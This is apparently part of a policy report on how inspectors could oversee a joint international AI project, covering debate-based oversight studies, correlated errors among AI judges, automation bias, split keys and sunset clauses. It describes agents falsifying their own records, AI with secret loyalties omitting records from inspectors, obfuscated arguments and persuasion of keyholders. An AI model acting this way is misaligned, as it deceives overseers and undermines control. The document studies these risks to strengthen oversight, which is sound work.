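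Recognizing falsification was harder. An AI search found 96 transcripts, about 7 percent, in which agents had falsified part of their own record. The search missed several other cases that the researchers knew of, so the true number was probably higher. All the falsifications they found were small and obvious tests, and subtler ones might have escaped both the AI and the people checking it.

### How debate is supposed to work

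The researchers could have fully checked the AI's analysis only by redoing it, which would have defeated the purpose. Scalable oversight is the study of how a weaker judge can supervise a more capable system, ideally without redoing its work. One of the best-known proposals is debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei introduced in *AI safety via debate* (2018).

Suppose the invented project wants to install a long and complicated software update. A debate about it might go like this:

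- The project's AI tells the panel that the update only makes the data centers run faster.
- An equally capable AI looks for a flaw and points to one line, which it says copies files from a member government.
- The project's AI replies that the line does something harmless, and the two argue for a few rounds.
- An inspector who couldn't have reviewed the whole update examines that line and decides who is right.

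Using debate between AIs for oversight rests on the hope that lying is harder than exposing a lie, because a liar has to defend every part of a false story against an opponent that needs to find only one flaw. If that is true, an AI trained to win debates should learn to tell the truth, and the judge needs to understand only the point the two sides disagree on.

Debate may not expose every lie. Suppose a false conclusion rests on 1,000 plausible steps, one of which is wrong. The honest debater might detect that the conclusion is false but be unable to identify the wrong step. If it can challenge only one step and has to guess, it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the error. Otherwise, the judge sees its challenge fail. Researchers call this the problem of obfuscated arguments, and they have designed forms of debate that should reduce it in theory. But a project with something to hide would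 have a strong reason to argue this way.

More capable AI could make oversight easier or harder. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites earlier research in which larger models were better critics but also gave answers that were harder to criticize. AI critics sometimes report problems that don't exist.

### What the early experiments found

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reported the most encouraging early result. Judges chose between two answers to a question about a story they couldn't read. Two AI debaters who could read the story each argued for a different answer and quoted from the text. The debate raised accuracy from 48 to 76 percent for AI judges and from 60 to 88 percent for human judges. Guessing would have given 50 percent.

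Elasky and colleagues note that debate's advantage weakens when the judge can read the passage, so much of this gain may have come from the evidence the debaters quoted.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics, programming and logic, and compared it with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an answer unopposed. Debate generally did better than consultancy, but by less than in some earlier work. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate wasn't consistently better than letting the judge answer alone.

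*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) examines how well a weaker overseer can check a stronger system as the gap in capability between them grows. It models oversight as a game between the two and measures each player's strength with an Elo rating, as in chess. A player rated 400 points higher than an opponent should win about 10 games out of 11.

They also considered nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. With a general capability gap of 400 points between the first overseer and the final system, they estimated how often oversight would succeed in four games:

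| Game | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, in which players try to identify a hidden enemy | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code, in which the overseer looks for a hidden flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames, a simulated conflict between an AI and its overseer | 9.4% |

Debate did best by far but still failed almost half the time, and every success rate fell further when the system under scrutiny was stronger. The low success rate for finding hidden flaws in code is particularly relevant to an inspection panel, because a panel searching for a secret loyalty would also be looking for something a more capable system had hidden. These estimates come from games between language models, though, and their relevance depends on how well the games represent real oversight.

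### Debaters who don't believe what they say

Most debate experiments assign one AI the right answer and the other a wrong one, and treat the second as the liar. But an AI might believe a wrong answer and defend it as well as its opponent defends the right one. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester et al., 2025) therefore tested whether AI argues better for what it believes.

The researchers asked four models 300 questions about moral dilemmas and contentious issues, such as whether AGI threatens humanity. They kept the 145 questions that every model answered consistently when the wording changed, and treated those answers as the models' beliefs. They then described the judge to each model as someone likely to disagree with it, and let the model choose which side to defend. The actual judge was a weaker model told to be objective.

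The models tended to choose the side they thought the judge would like. But they were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed, which supports the idea behind debate. However, when another AI compared a model's arguments directly, it rated those against the model's beliefs as better, especially for clarity and relevance. An inspector who judged a case by how well it was written might therefore favor arguments the model didn't believe.

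When the debaters took turns, the second speaker also had an advantage, because the first couldn't answer the final argument. An assembly could avoid this by having the project and its opponent submit their arguments at the same time. But the questions had no correct answers, so the experiment can't show whether any of this led the judge closer to the truth.

### Newer results

Elasky and colleagues tested a simpler form of debate in May 2026. A strong model answered a programming problem or a logic puzzle, then acted as a critic and said whether it agreed with the answer and why. A weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. The researchers compared this with consultancy, using a score that gives equal weight to the judge's accuracy on right answers and on wrong ones, so a judge can't do well by approving everything.

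| Task | Strong model | Judge | Problems each could solve alone | Change in judge's score with debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 74% and 65% | +14.0 points |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 68% and 59% | +1.4 (may be chance) |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65% and 52% | −0.2 (may be chance) |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 63% and 13% | +14.0 points |
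| Logic | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 61% and 29% | +15.7 points |

In the Gemini experiment, the judge benefited a lot from a critic even though it could solve only about an eighth of the puzzles alone. The gain for the first pair of Qwen models fell to 7.3 points with simpler instructions.

Where debate helped, the judge approved wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right ones about as often as before. The critic could give the judge something specific to check, such as an input that made a program fail.

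Debate seemed to help only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. In the two pairs where debate made no difference, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked answers much less often once it had a critic's opinion to summarize. This drop in checking looks a lot like the automation bias that Caputo worries about in people. Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairs of models are too few to establish a general rule.

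Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. The judge did about as well with one independent critique as with a full debate, which would help a panel with a limited budget.

Debate may help people more than it helps weaker AI models. In October 2026, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reported five experiments with 507 people and more than 40 experiments with AI judges, using debates about ten scientific and technological discoveries that require expert knowledge. Debate helped people correct their judgments, and less confident people benefited more. Weaker AI judges showed no comparable gain in most settings, and the effect on their accuracy ranged from a significant improvement to a decline.

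This is awkward for overseers, who would want AI to do most of the judging because there is so much of it. If each of the panel's 30 inspectors judged one debate every half hour for eight hours a day, the panel would judge 28,800 debates between sittings of the assembly, compared with the agents' three billion decisions.

Weaker judges might do better if the two AIs cooperated instead of debating. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), the AIs work through their disagreement step by step, and the judge checks the agreement they reach. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as advisers, this method beat debate by an average of 6.3 percent for the weakest judges but did worse by 3.7 and 2.8 percent for two stronger groups. A weak judge may find it easier to check an agreement than to choose between two sophisticated arguments.

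The comparison comes from a single pair of advisers, and cooperation is risky in an inspection. If the panel's AI tended to accept the project's account, as METR's analysis agents often did with the transcripts they read, the two AIs could agree on something false and leave the panel with no disagreement to examine.

### From experiments to inspections

Even a modest improvement in recognition could make a panel much more likely to find a violation. In the earlier example of a log with 10 violations, a panel that read everything but recognized only 2 percent of violations had an 18 percent chance of finding any. If an AI critic raised the recognition rate to 12 percent, that chance would rise to 72 percent, again assuming independent detections.

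The experiments don't show that a critic would have this effect, though. In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, at least a quarter of the strong models' answers would have been wrong if the models did as well as they did alone. Violations in a project's records might be far rarer, and false alarms could then overwhelm the panel, as they could with AI whistleblowers. If inspectors needed half an hour to review each alarm, false alarms would take up all of their time once the AI wrongly flagged about one in every 100,000 of the project's three billion actions.

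Most of these tasks also had known answers, so researchers could run a program or look up the correct answer to find out whether the critic was helping the judge. A panel would rarely get such feedback. Old investigations would be an unreliable test of its AI, because the outcome of a famous case like the Boeing 737 MAX might be in the model's training data. The panel could instead test the AI on fictional records with planted violations, as long as they resembled real records closely enough.

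Some disputes, such as whether a rule covers a particular model, have no answer to look up. Debate could bring out the best arguments on each side, but the assembly would still have to decide what the rule meant. Caputo similarly thinks AI should show legislators the trade-offs in a decision about values and leave the decision to them.

In their experiment, Khan and colleagues also let both debaters read the whole story, so either could quote a passage that exposed a false claim. But the panel's AI could read only what the project had given it or what inspectors had found. If the project had left a data center out of its records, the critic might have no passage to quote.

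Debate might not help with a misleading test either. If the project had chosen a safety test that many dangerous models could pass, both debaters could truthfully agree that the new model had passed it. A good critic might point out that the test was too easy and suggest a better one, but this would help only if the panel had the power to demand it.

The experimenters also controlled the debaters' training and instructions. Khan and colleagues made both debaters more persuasive and found that judges became more accurate. An organization would want to make only its own side more persuasive. If it had a copy of the AI that the panel used as a judge, it could privately test thousands of arguments on that copy and present the one that worked best.

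If the project had exclusive access to the best AI, the panel's critic would also be weaker than the system it was criticizing, perhaps much weaker. Elasky and colleagues used the same strong model to write and criticize each answer, and only the judge was weaker. With a weaker critic, debate might lose much of its value. The panel's situation would be closer to the games that Engels and colleagues studied, in which the overseer faced a stronger opponent and had only about a 10 percent chance of finding a flaw hidden in code.

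## Whose AI would the overseers use?

How weak the panel's critic would be depends on where the panel gets its AI. It could use the organization's own system, pay for a rival developer's, download an open model, which anyone can copy and run on their own computers, or build its own.

| Source | How far behind the organization's AI | Cost to the overseers | Who could tamper with it |
|---|---|---|---|
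| The organization | Level, if it shares its best model | Low, if it also provides the computing | The organization |
| A rival developer | Slightly behind or level, if a rival exists | Commercial prices | The rival, which might want the organization to look guilty |
| An open model | About four months in general, more in hacking | Mostly computing | Its developer, or outsiders who plant material in its training data |
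| The overseers themselves | Probably further behind than the best open model | Millions of dollars or far more, plus scarce staff | The overseers' staff and suppliers |

The organization's own AI is the easiest for overseers to get. OpenAI, for example, supplied the model and the computing power for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

A rival company's AI can be nearly as capable as that of the company being overseen. The research organization Epoch AI combines many tests into one capability score. In spring 2026 it gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 a score of 158, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 157 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 156. A panel overseeing one of these companies could have used another's model with little loss of capability, at least compared with what the company had released.

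Building a model is expensive mainly if it has to be among the best. Epoch estimates that Kimi K2.5, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train. That would cost about $8 million if a rented chip does 400 trillion useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour. xAI's Grok 4 had reached about the same score six months earlier, but Epoch estimates that it took 5 × 10²⁶ operations, which would cost nearly $700 million on the same assumptions. Epoch labels its Grok 4 estimate speculative, and neither dollar figure includes staff, data or failed experiments. A panel would probably do better to adapt an open model than to train one from scratch.

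### How much a lag of months matters

Epoch found in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on Epoch's index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The lag seems to be longer in hacking. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated four to seven months, down from six to ten, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. The general figure may also be too low. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones and suggests that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

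A few months' lag would hardly matter for much of a panel's reading. An explicit instruction to spy on a member government is no harder to recognize when the project has a newer model. Open models can also do some difficult technical work. Epoch reported in October that one of them, GLM-5.3, had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on versions that still lacked them, for roughly $1,000 each.

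The lag matters more when the project's AI is trying to hide something from the panel's AI, and it matters most if progress speeds up. If AI research inside the project becomes ten times faster and the panel stays four months behind, that gap equals 40 months of progress at the old pace, a little more than the time between GPT-4 and GPT-5.5.

Overseers can also fall behind because a developer restricts its best system. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it limited the model's full hacking capabilities to a small group of testers, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, but an inspector investigating a break-in by the project's AI might need that help. There are still good reasons for such limits. AISI points out that the gap between closed and open models gives defenders time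 to prepare before attackers get similar tools.

A project with a monopoly would make this worse. Under Forethought's plan, member countries would stop training frontier models outside the project, so no rival in those countries could supply the panel with a model. Open models might still come from elsewhere, and several of the strongest in Epoch's data are Chinese, but members might not want their inspectors to depend on a country outside the project. If open models stopped improving, the panel would fall another month behind the project every month. In its work on coups, Forethought advises governments to avoid a single centralized project unless they need one to reduce other risks.

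### Secret loyalties

An inspector who used the project's AI would have to trust that the organization she was inspecting had not given the AI a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve a particular person or group. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* distinguishes narrow loyalties, where the model does one fixed thing in response to a certain signal, from broad ones, where it looks for opportunities to help that person or group in every situation and chooses its own way to do so, as a human spy might.

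Suppose the project's director has made its AI loyal to herself. An inspector asks the AI for every record of access to member governments' systems. It provides 4,000 genuine records but leaves out the two that name the director. If the inspector checks a hundred of these, she will find them all accurate.

Running the AI on the panel's own computers wouldn't solve this, because the copy would have the same loyalty as the original. Retraining the copy might not remove that loyalty. The research agenda cites work in which hidden behaviors survived safety training.

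Today's AI is probably not capable of sophisticated loyalties. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, think current models lack the intelligence, agency and awareness of their situation to scheme on someone's behalf, though they might gain these abilities soon. In the nearest public example, from July 2025, Grok 4 consulted Elon Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. Musk owns xAI, which made Grok, and xAI said the behavior was unintended. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* cites this case and notes that researchers have already trained simple loyalties into open models as a demonstration.

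Auditors find it hard to detect such loyalties from outside. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, found that questioning small models rarely exposed a planted loyalty and that checking the training data worked better. Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman describe an earlier experiment in which auditors found a hidden goal only when they had the training data and the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior). Anyone can examine an open model's weights, but its developers often keep the training data private.

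Whether the panel can uncover a hidden behavior also depends on how the developer trained the model. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviors, including secret geopolitical loyalties, and found that some kinds of training made the behavior much harder to uncover. A clean result is less reassuring if the project could have trained its model to hide such behavior from the panel's tests.

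The panel could look for the effects of a loyalty instead. It could plant fictional violations in test records, change only the name of the person responsible, and see whether the AI reports them equally often. If it reports 45 of 50 violations when they implicate an ordinary manager but only 30 of the same 50 when they implicate the director, something is wrong. The test could miss a loyalty to someone the panel hadn't thought to name, and a capable model might recognize that it is being tested.

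### Checkers with the same blind spots

An AI can also fail as a checker even if it is loyal. If the project's AI wrongly learned from its training data to classify a certain kind of network traffic as harmless, a checker built from the same model will probably classify it the same way, and so might approve the mistake.

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, compared same-model and mixed-model reviews of 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written, each with five planted errors. Two fresh reviews by Opus 4.6 found 42.7 percent of the errors, while one review by Opus 4.6 and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 together found 56.7 percent. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did about as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4's ability and not from its being a different model. Song also couldn't verify the original records of the same-model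 reviews.

*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) found no large effect when two models checked their own reasoning or that of a model from the same family. The models caught more errors than usual in some conditions and fewer in others. The test was too small to detect a difference of less than about 20 percentage points, so a moderate effect could still exist.

An AI from a different supplier may be less independent than it looks. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two answers was better. Each model was right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56.

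The paper uses the correlation between judges' errors to calculate how many independent judges a group is equivalent to. For *n* judges with an average error correlation of *ρ*, that number is *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*). Three judges with a correlation of 0.56 are equivalent to 3 / 2.12, or about 1.4, independent judges. Agreement among three leading models therefore provides much less evidence than agreement among three independent experts would.

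The same arithmetic applies to finding violations. Suppose two AI checkers each recognize 20 percent of the violations they read. If their misses are independent, between them they recognize 36 percent. If their misses have a correlation of 0.56, they recognize only 27 percent, and if they miss exactly the same violations, the total stays at 20 percent.

Studies disagree about how much the supplier matters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer shared more errors. Hossain and colleagues found that leading models from different companies were about as correlated as three Gemini models from Google. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that errors become more alike as models become more capable, which would be a problem for overseers who bought only the most capable models.

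Adding weaker models can make a panel's judgments more independent. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, leading models shared few errors with small open ones, and adding five open models to six leading ones raised the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. However, the majority's accuracy rose only from 90.0 to 91.5 percent, and the three strongest models alone reached 93.3 percent. A panel might therefore use an open model to flag disagreements for inspectors to examine, instead of giving it an equal vote.

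### When inspectors lean on AI

Inspectors who examine these disagreements have to keep using their own judgment, and automation bias makes this harder, even for experts. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* cites flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots ignored problems that an automated system had missed, or followed its faulty prompts. The pilots made errors about 55 percent of the time, even though they had the information they needed to catch the mistake.

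In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues found something similar among doctors. They asked 27 radiologists to rate breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Inexperienced radiologists were right about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 20 percent when it was wrong. The most experienced fell from 82 to 46 percent. So hiring experienced inspectors would help, but it wouldn't be enough.

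People may also lose skills they stop practicing. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the colon. In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28 percent of patients before the clinics introduced it and in 22 percent afterwards. The researchers didn't assign clinics at random, so changes in patients or workload may explain some of the drop.

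A panel that lost its skills would be less able to notice when its AI was mistaken or disloyal. The World Economic Forum article suggests regular practice without AI, as pilots practice flying without the autopilot. If the invented panel's inspectors spent one day in ten reading logs without AI, at one action a minute, they would read about 86,000 actions between sittings of the assembly. With 10 violations per million actions, they would expect to come across fewer than one. The panel would need to plant extra violations to give inspectors useful practice and to measure how many its AI missed.

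### What proposals ask for, and what exists

#### A legal right to equal access

Forethought recommends that developers share their most capable AI with several independent parties, and that governments build technical expertise in the legislature as well as the executive. An inspection panel would have equal access only if it could use unreleased models and restricted functions from the day the project began to use them.

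No law appears to give any overseer the right to use a company's model to investigate that company. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission have a company's model evaluated, but that is a different right. Anthropic's agreement with METR comes closer in some respects, but it is voluntary.

#### A separate copy and a computing budget

With its own copy of the model on its own computers, the panel could keep its questions private and make sure nobody changed the model between inspections. This is technically possible, since anyone can run a copy of an open model, and closed models already run on classified military networks, according to the research agenda on secret loyalties. But no oversight body appears to be guaranteed a copy of the closed model used by the organization it oversees.

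The panel would also need enough computing power to run its copy. If it could run 1 percent as many agents as the project, it would have 300, and each would have to check the work of 100 project agents. Some public bodies don't depend on AI companies for computing power. The British government funds AISI's, for example, though AISI is a research institute and can't compel companies to answer to it.

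#### Several suppliers

Buying from several suppliers is the most common of these conditions. Dillingham and colleagues report that the US government signed agreements for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in August 2025, and that congressional offices largely use the same commercial products as the public. A panel could run each search on two systems and investigate any record that only one found. That could expose the two records that the director's loyal AI left out, provided the second system could search the original logs. Staff who can choose between chatbots but use only one don't get this protection, and a monopoly would remove the choice.

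#### Independent testing

The research agenda recommends that governments get their evaluation tools from a different source than the systems they evaluate. Little of the existing outside testing covers secret loyalties. Apollo's work at OpenAI, for instance, concerns models that covertly work against their developers' intentions. A loyalty planted by OpenAI's leaders would fit those intentions, so Apollo could confirm all four of its claims and still miss it.

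Dillingham and colleagues see a similar conflict of interest in the US government. The agencies able to test frontier models for secret loyalties all belong to the executive branch, which also buys AI and has power over the companies that make it. These agencies have good reason to look for loyalty to a foreign state or a company, but less to look for loyalty to the president or another senior official. Dillingham and colleagues propose a technical team that would answer to Congress and have a legal right to test the models the government uses, but Congress hasn't created one.

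A joint project would have the same problem if all its testers came from one member government, since the project's AI might secretly serve that government. The panel would need testers from several members, each with access to the training data.

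## Which limits would hold if overseers were outmatched?

Even good testers might miss a secret loyalty, and inspectors can't act on violations they don't find. A structural limit restricts what the organization can do alone, so it might hold even if the overseers understood little of what was going on. For instance, if the hypothetical project can't run a new model without keys that other governments hold, it needs their agreement even if it hides its plans well.

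Plans for joint projects and for government AI contain six main limits of this kind. Many take up only a sentence or two of a longer proposal.

### Splitting control of the AI

Forethought proposes two safeguards in case the US tries to take over the joint project after the project has built AGI. Each founding member would hold part of the encrypted model weights, and six of the nine would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them. The project would also spread its data centers across the founding countries, with half in the US, and the leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches. Forethought says splitting the weights may not be technically feasible. Its draft treaty includes neither the split weights nor the kill switches.

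Cryptographers have known how to split a key since 1979. In the simplest version, the key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each holder gets one point on the line. Any two holders can draw the line and read off the key. One holder learns nothing, because lines through a single point can cross the axis anywhere. With a curve that takes six points to determine, recovering the key takes six holders.

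Protecting the weights themselves is harder. The project has a complete copy of them while it trains a model, and it has to decrypt them to run the model. Anyone who copies the weights at either time no longer needs the keys. The keyholders would therefore need hardware that they all trusted and that nobody could copy the weights from.

#### Winning over the keyholders

Suppose five of nine keyholders must agree before the hypothetical project can use its most powerful model without restrictions. If the project wins over each keyholder independently with probability *p*, it wins over exactly *k* of them with probability C(9, *k*) × *pᵏ* × (1 − *p*)⁹⁻ᵏ, where C(9, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* keyholders from nine. Summing these probabilities for *k* = 5 to 9 gives the chance that the project wins over enough keyholders.

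| Chance of winning over each keyholder | Five of nine must agree | Six of nine must agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 2.5% |
| 0.5 | 50.0% | 25.4% |
| 0.6 | 73.3% | 48.3% |

When five keyholders must agree, doubling the project's chance of persuading each one from 0.3 to 0.6 makes it about seven times as likely to succeed. A split key that would resist ordinary lobbyists might therefore fail against a much more persuasive AI.

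The real odds could be worse, partly because a US government that wanted to take over would already hold one key under Forethought's rule of six. It would need five of the other eight, which it would get 5.8 percent of the time if its chance of getting each key were 0.3, and 59 percent of the time if that chance were 0.6.

The keyholders also might not decide independently. If they all faced the same emergency or asked the same AI for advice, they might all agree or all refuse. If each had a 0.3 chance of agreeing, the project's chance of getting their approval would then be 30 percent instead of 10.

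It could also keep asking. If it made a fresh attempt every quarter, each with a 9.9 percent chance of success, it would have a 34 percent chance of succeeding at least once within a year. One success would be enough if it then copied the weights.

Kill switches are harder to defeat by persuasion if any one leader can use them alone, but Forethought's plan doesn't specify whether one could. If so, the project would have to persuade all nine leaders not to shut it down, and with a 60 percent chance of persuading each, it would succeed only 1 percent of the time. But if each leader had a 2 percent chance per year of shutting the project down by mistake or for political gain, there would be a 17 percent chance per year that at least one did. A kill switch also helps only if somebody sees a reason to use it, because the model keeps running if the leaders do nothing, whereas it stays locked if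 keyholders do nothing.

#### The internet's master key

The master key for the internet's directory of addresses has been under split control since 2010. It underpins the digital signatures that let computers detect forged entries in the directory. ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates the directory, keeps copies of the key in secure hardware at two American sites. Each site has seven outside volunteers who hold the physical keys to boxes of smartcards, and ICANN normally needs at least three of those volunteers to use the master key. It uses the master key about four times a year, in ceremonies that it streams online.

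No one is known to have misused the master key. But in February 2020 the lock on a safe failed, and ICANN had to postpone a ceremony by four days. In April the pandemic kept the volunteers from traveling, so several sent their keys to ICANN's staff, who used them while the volunteers watched by video.

ICANN had a good reason for this and did it openly. Still, the organization that the split was supposed to restrain ended up with enough keys to act alone, and the volunteers only had to be persuaded that travel was impractical. A joint AI project could easily have emergencies too, and its AI might be good at finding or exaggerating them. ICANN's experience is also little evidence of how split control would fare against an organization determined to defeat it.

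### Several suppliers and shared capabilities

Rival developers give overseers a choice of tools and also limit the project's power directly. A government with comparable AI could defend its own networks against the project and wouldn't depend on it for hospitals or weapons. Forethought suggests any government-led project should guarantee access in a way that stops one company from controlling the whole system. It also wants legislatures and courts to use more AI.

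Members could require the project to share each new model with several outside parties within 30 days. That would cap the project's lead, though the deadline would have to shorten as research sped up.

Sharing models gives thieves more places to steal them from. Several suppliers may also be less independent than they seem. If they were all American companies, one government might be able to order them all to cut off the panel. This limit would be impossible if a joint project had a monopoly on frontier AI.

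### Narrow mandates

Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* proposes a smaller monopoly. The project would control only training runs above a certain size that were aimed either at AI that could meaningfully automate AI research or chip design, or at other potentially catastrophic technologies, such as engineered pathogens. Companies could still develop other AI, and governments would pay for especially helpful kinds, such as AI for forecasting, policy analysis and finding agreements between countries.

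Forethought describes two ways to enforce the ban. Companies could need permission for every training run above the size threshold, or they could train freely but break the law if the resulting model was much better at automating AI research. It calls the first more restrictive and the second riskier. Either way, it expects the rules to affect only a handful of companies, so the project could audit models during training or place supervisors inside the companies. These companies could still make large profits legally and would face severe penalties for cheating. Forethought compares the ban to laws against financial fraud, which work without a complete definition of fraud.

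The draft treaty sets the threshold at 10²⁷ operations. Under the cost assumptions used earlier, a training run of that size would cost about $1.4 billion, which is hard to hide. But newer models can match older ones with far less computing, as Kimi K2.5 apparently did with Grok 4, so dangerous models would soon fall below a fixed threshold. The treaty lets the project change the threshold, and therefore decide how much computing its potential rivals could use in training.

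Forethought acknowledges that its list could miss a dangerous capability and that outsiders might retrain a permitted model into a prohibited one. A reader also doubted that anyone could clearly separate AI that does AI research from other AI. Programming is a large part of such research, so a ban could easily cover ordinary programming tools or miss dangerous ones.

A bigger problem for an inspection panel is that the proposal restricts everyone except the project, which would still have AI that automates AI research. Forethought considers this the most worrying capability, partly because it could turn a small lead into a decisive advantage. The panel would get good outside tools for reading and forecasting, but the project could still use its AI to build far more capable ones.

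To restrain the project, a mandate would also have to limit how the project used its AI, for example by forbidding surveillance of member governments. Under the draft treaty, members promise not to use AI to violate other countries' sovereignty. But enforcing the treaty takes two thirds of the votes, so the US, with 52 percent, could block any action against itself.

### Authority and money that run out

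A sunset clause ends an organization's authority on a set date unless the organization wins a vote to continue. Without such a clause, overseers normally have to win a vote to stop it. Forethought suggests sunset clauses for government-led AI projects and, in the summary of its series on joint projects, calls for "explicitly interim" arrangements.

Its draft treaty would have members agree on permanent arrangements within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came sooner. If AGI quickly speeds up AI research, the project might have a decisive advantage well before that deadline. The draft also doesn't explain what happens if members miss it.

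Intelsat's members faced that problem. They aimed to replace their interim 1964 agreement by 1970 but took until 1973, and the interim agreement stayed in force until then. The US eventually accepted a smaller share of the votes, although American rockets launched Intelsat's satellites. A country with a decisive advantage in AI would have much less reason to give up votes.

A sunset clause helps more when renewal requires a larger majority. Suppose again that 110 of the invented assembly's 200 members oppose the project and the rest support it. The project has to win over only 11 opponents if a simple majority can renew its authority, but 44, or 40 percent of them, if renewal takes two thirds. The two-thirds requirement is a much stronger defense, though AI has already persuaded 48 percent of opponents in online experiments.

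#### A surveillance power that expired

American surveillance law has long used sunset clauses. After the September 11 attacks in 2001, Congress passed the Patriot Act and put expiry dates on several of the powers it granted. One of them, Section 215, let investigators obtain business records relevant to terrorism cases. In 2006 a secret court began letting the National Security Agency use it to collect Americans' phone records in bulk.

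Congress extended Section 215 four times between 2009 and 2011, and many members voted without knowing that the NSA was using it to collect phone records in bulk. Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, revealed the program to the press in 2013. When Section 215 next came up for renewal, the program's supporters needed a new law and couldn't get one on their terms, so the power lapsed on June 1, 2015. Congress restored it the next day in a law that ended the bulk collection. The power lapsed again in March 2020, when the House and Senate couldn't agree on a renewal, though investigators could still use it in cases already under way.

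The expiry date accomplished little until members learned what they were renewing. It then gave opponents leverage they wouldn't otherwise have had. An AI project that kept its violations secret could probably win renewals as easily as the agency did before 2013.

#### A budget that lapses

An annual budget works the same way, and parliaments have more practice with it. But Forethought's project would sell access to its models and share the profits among its members. Once the project could pay for its own electricity and chips, the assembly could no longer stop it by withholding money. Members would also need to control its revenue, perhaps by having customers pay into an account that the project could draw on only with the assembly's approval each year.

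### AI that refuses unlawful orders

Staff might refuse an illegal order, and replacing them with AI removes that check unless the AI can refuse too. Forethought cites South Korea's 2024 constitutional crisis, when several military commanders refused orders and probably prevented something worse.

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes designing AI agents to refuse illegal orders and avoid illegal methods, especially when they work for governments. It calls the alternative an "AI henchman", which is loyal to its boss and obeys the law only to keep the boss out of trouble. The henchman would not worry about facing prison or a lawsuit itself, as a human official might.

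In one hypothetical case, an American prison warden punishes a prisoner by withholding medicine until his eyesight is permanently damaged. The prisoner could sue a human warden, and the state would probably pay the damages. If an AI agent ran the prison and tricked the medical staff into withholding the medicine, the prisoner might have nobody to sue. The AI isn't a legal person, the staff didn't know they were harming him, and in some states the government is immune.

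Because punishment after the event is weak in such cases, O'Keefe and colleagues want governments to test agents before using them in sensitive roles and to reject any that don't reliably follow the law. They also suggest backups, such as having courts cancel the decisions of lawless agents and designing AI chips that run only certified agents.

In the invented project, a law-following agent would refuse an order to read a member government's email even if the panel never heard about the order. Similarly, under the draft treaty, two thirds of the votes could set limits on the AI's guiding principles. Forethought thinks these limits should prevent the AI from being loyal to any one country or person.

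#### Which law, and who interprets it?

Current law gives an AI agent little to follow because legal duties apply to persons, as O'Keefe (2025) points out in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*. He and his colleagues propose that the law impose duties on AI agents without giving them the rights of persons. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, considers this the most feasible part of the plan. Spanish and British law already treat some investment funds similarly, allowing people to take legal action over a fund's conduct even though the fund isn't a legal person.

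Someone also has to decide what the law means. O'Keefe and colleagues consider having each agent predict how a court would rule, while ignoring the chance that its boss could bribe the judge or obtain a pardon. But courts never hear cases about many of the rules that bind governments. If every agent did follow the courts, a single judge might be able to change how all of them behave at once, which would give people a strong reason to try to influence that judge.

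A joint project would have further difficulties because its members' laws differ. Its agents would probably need to follow the project's own charter, as interpreted by someone independent. If the director's lawyers interpreted it, the agents would in effect be following the director.

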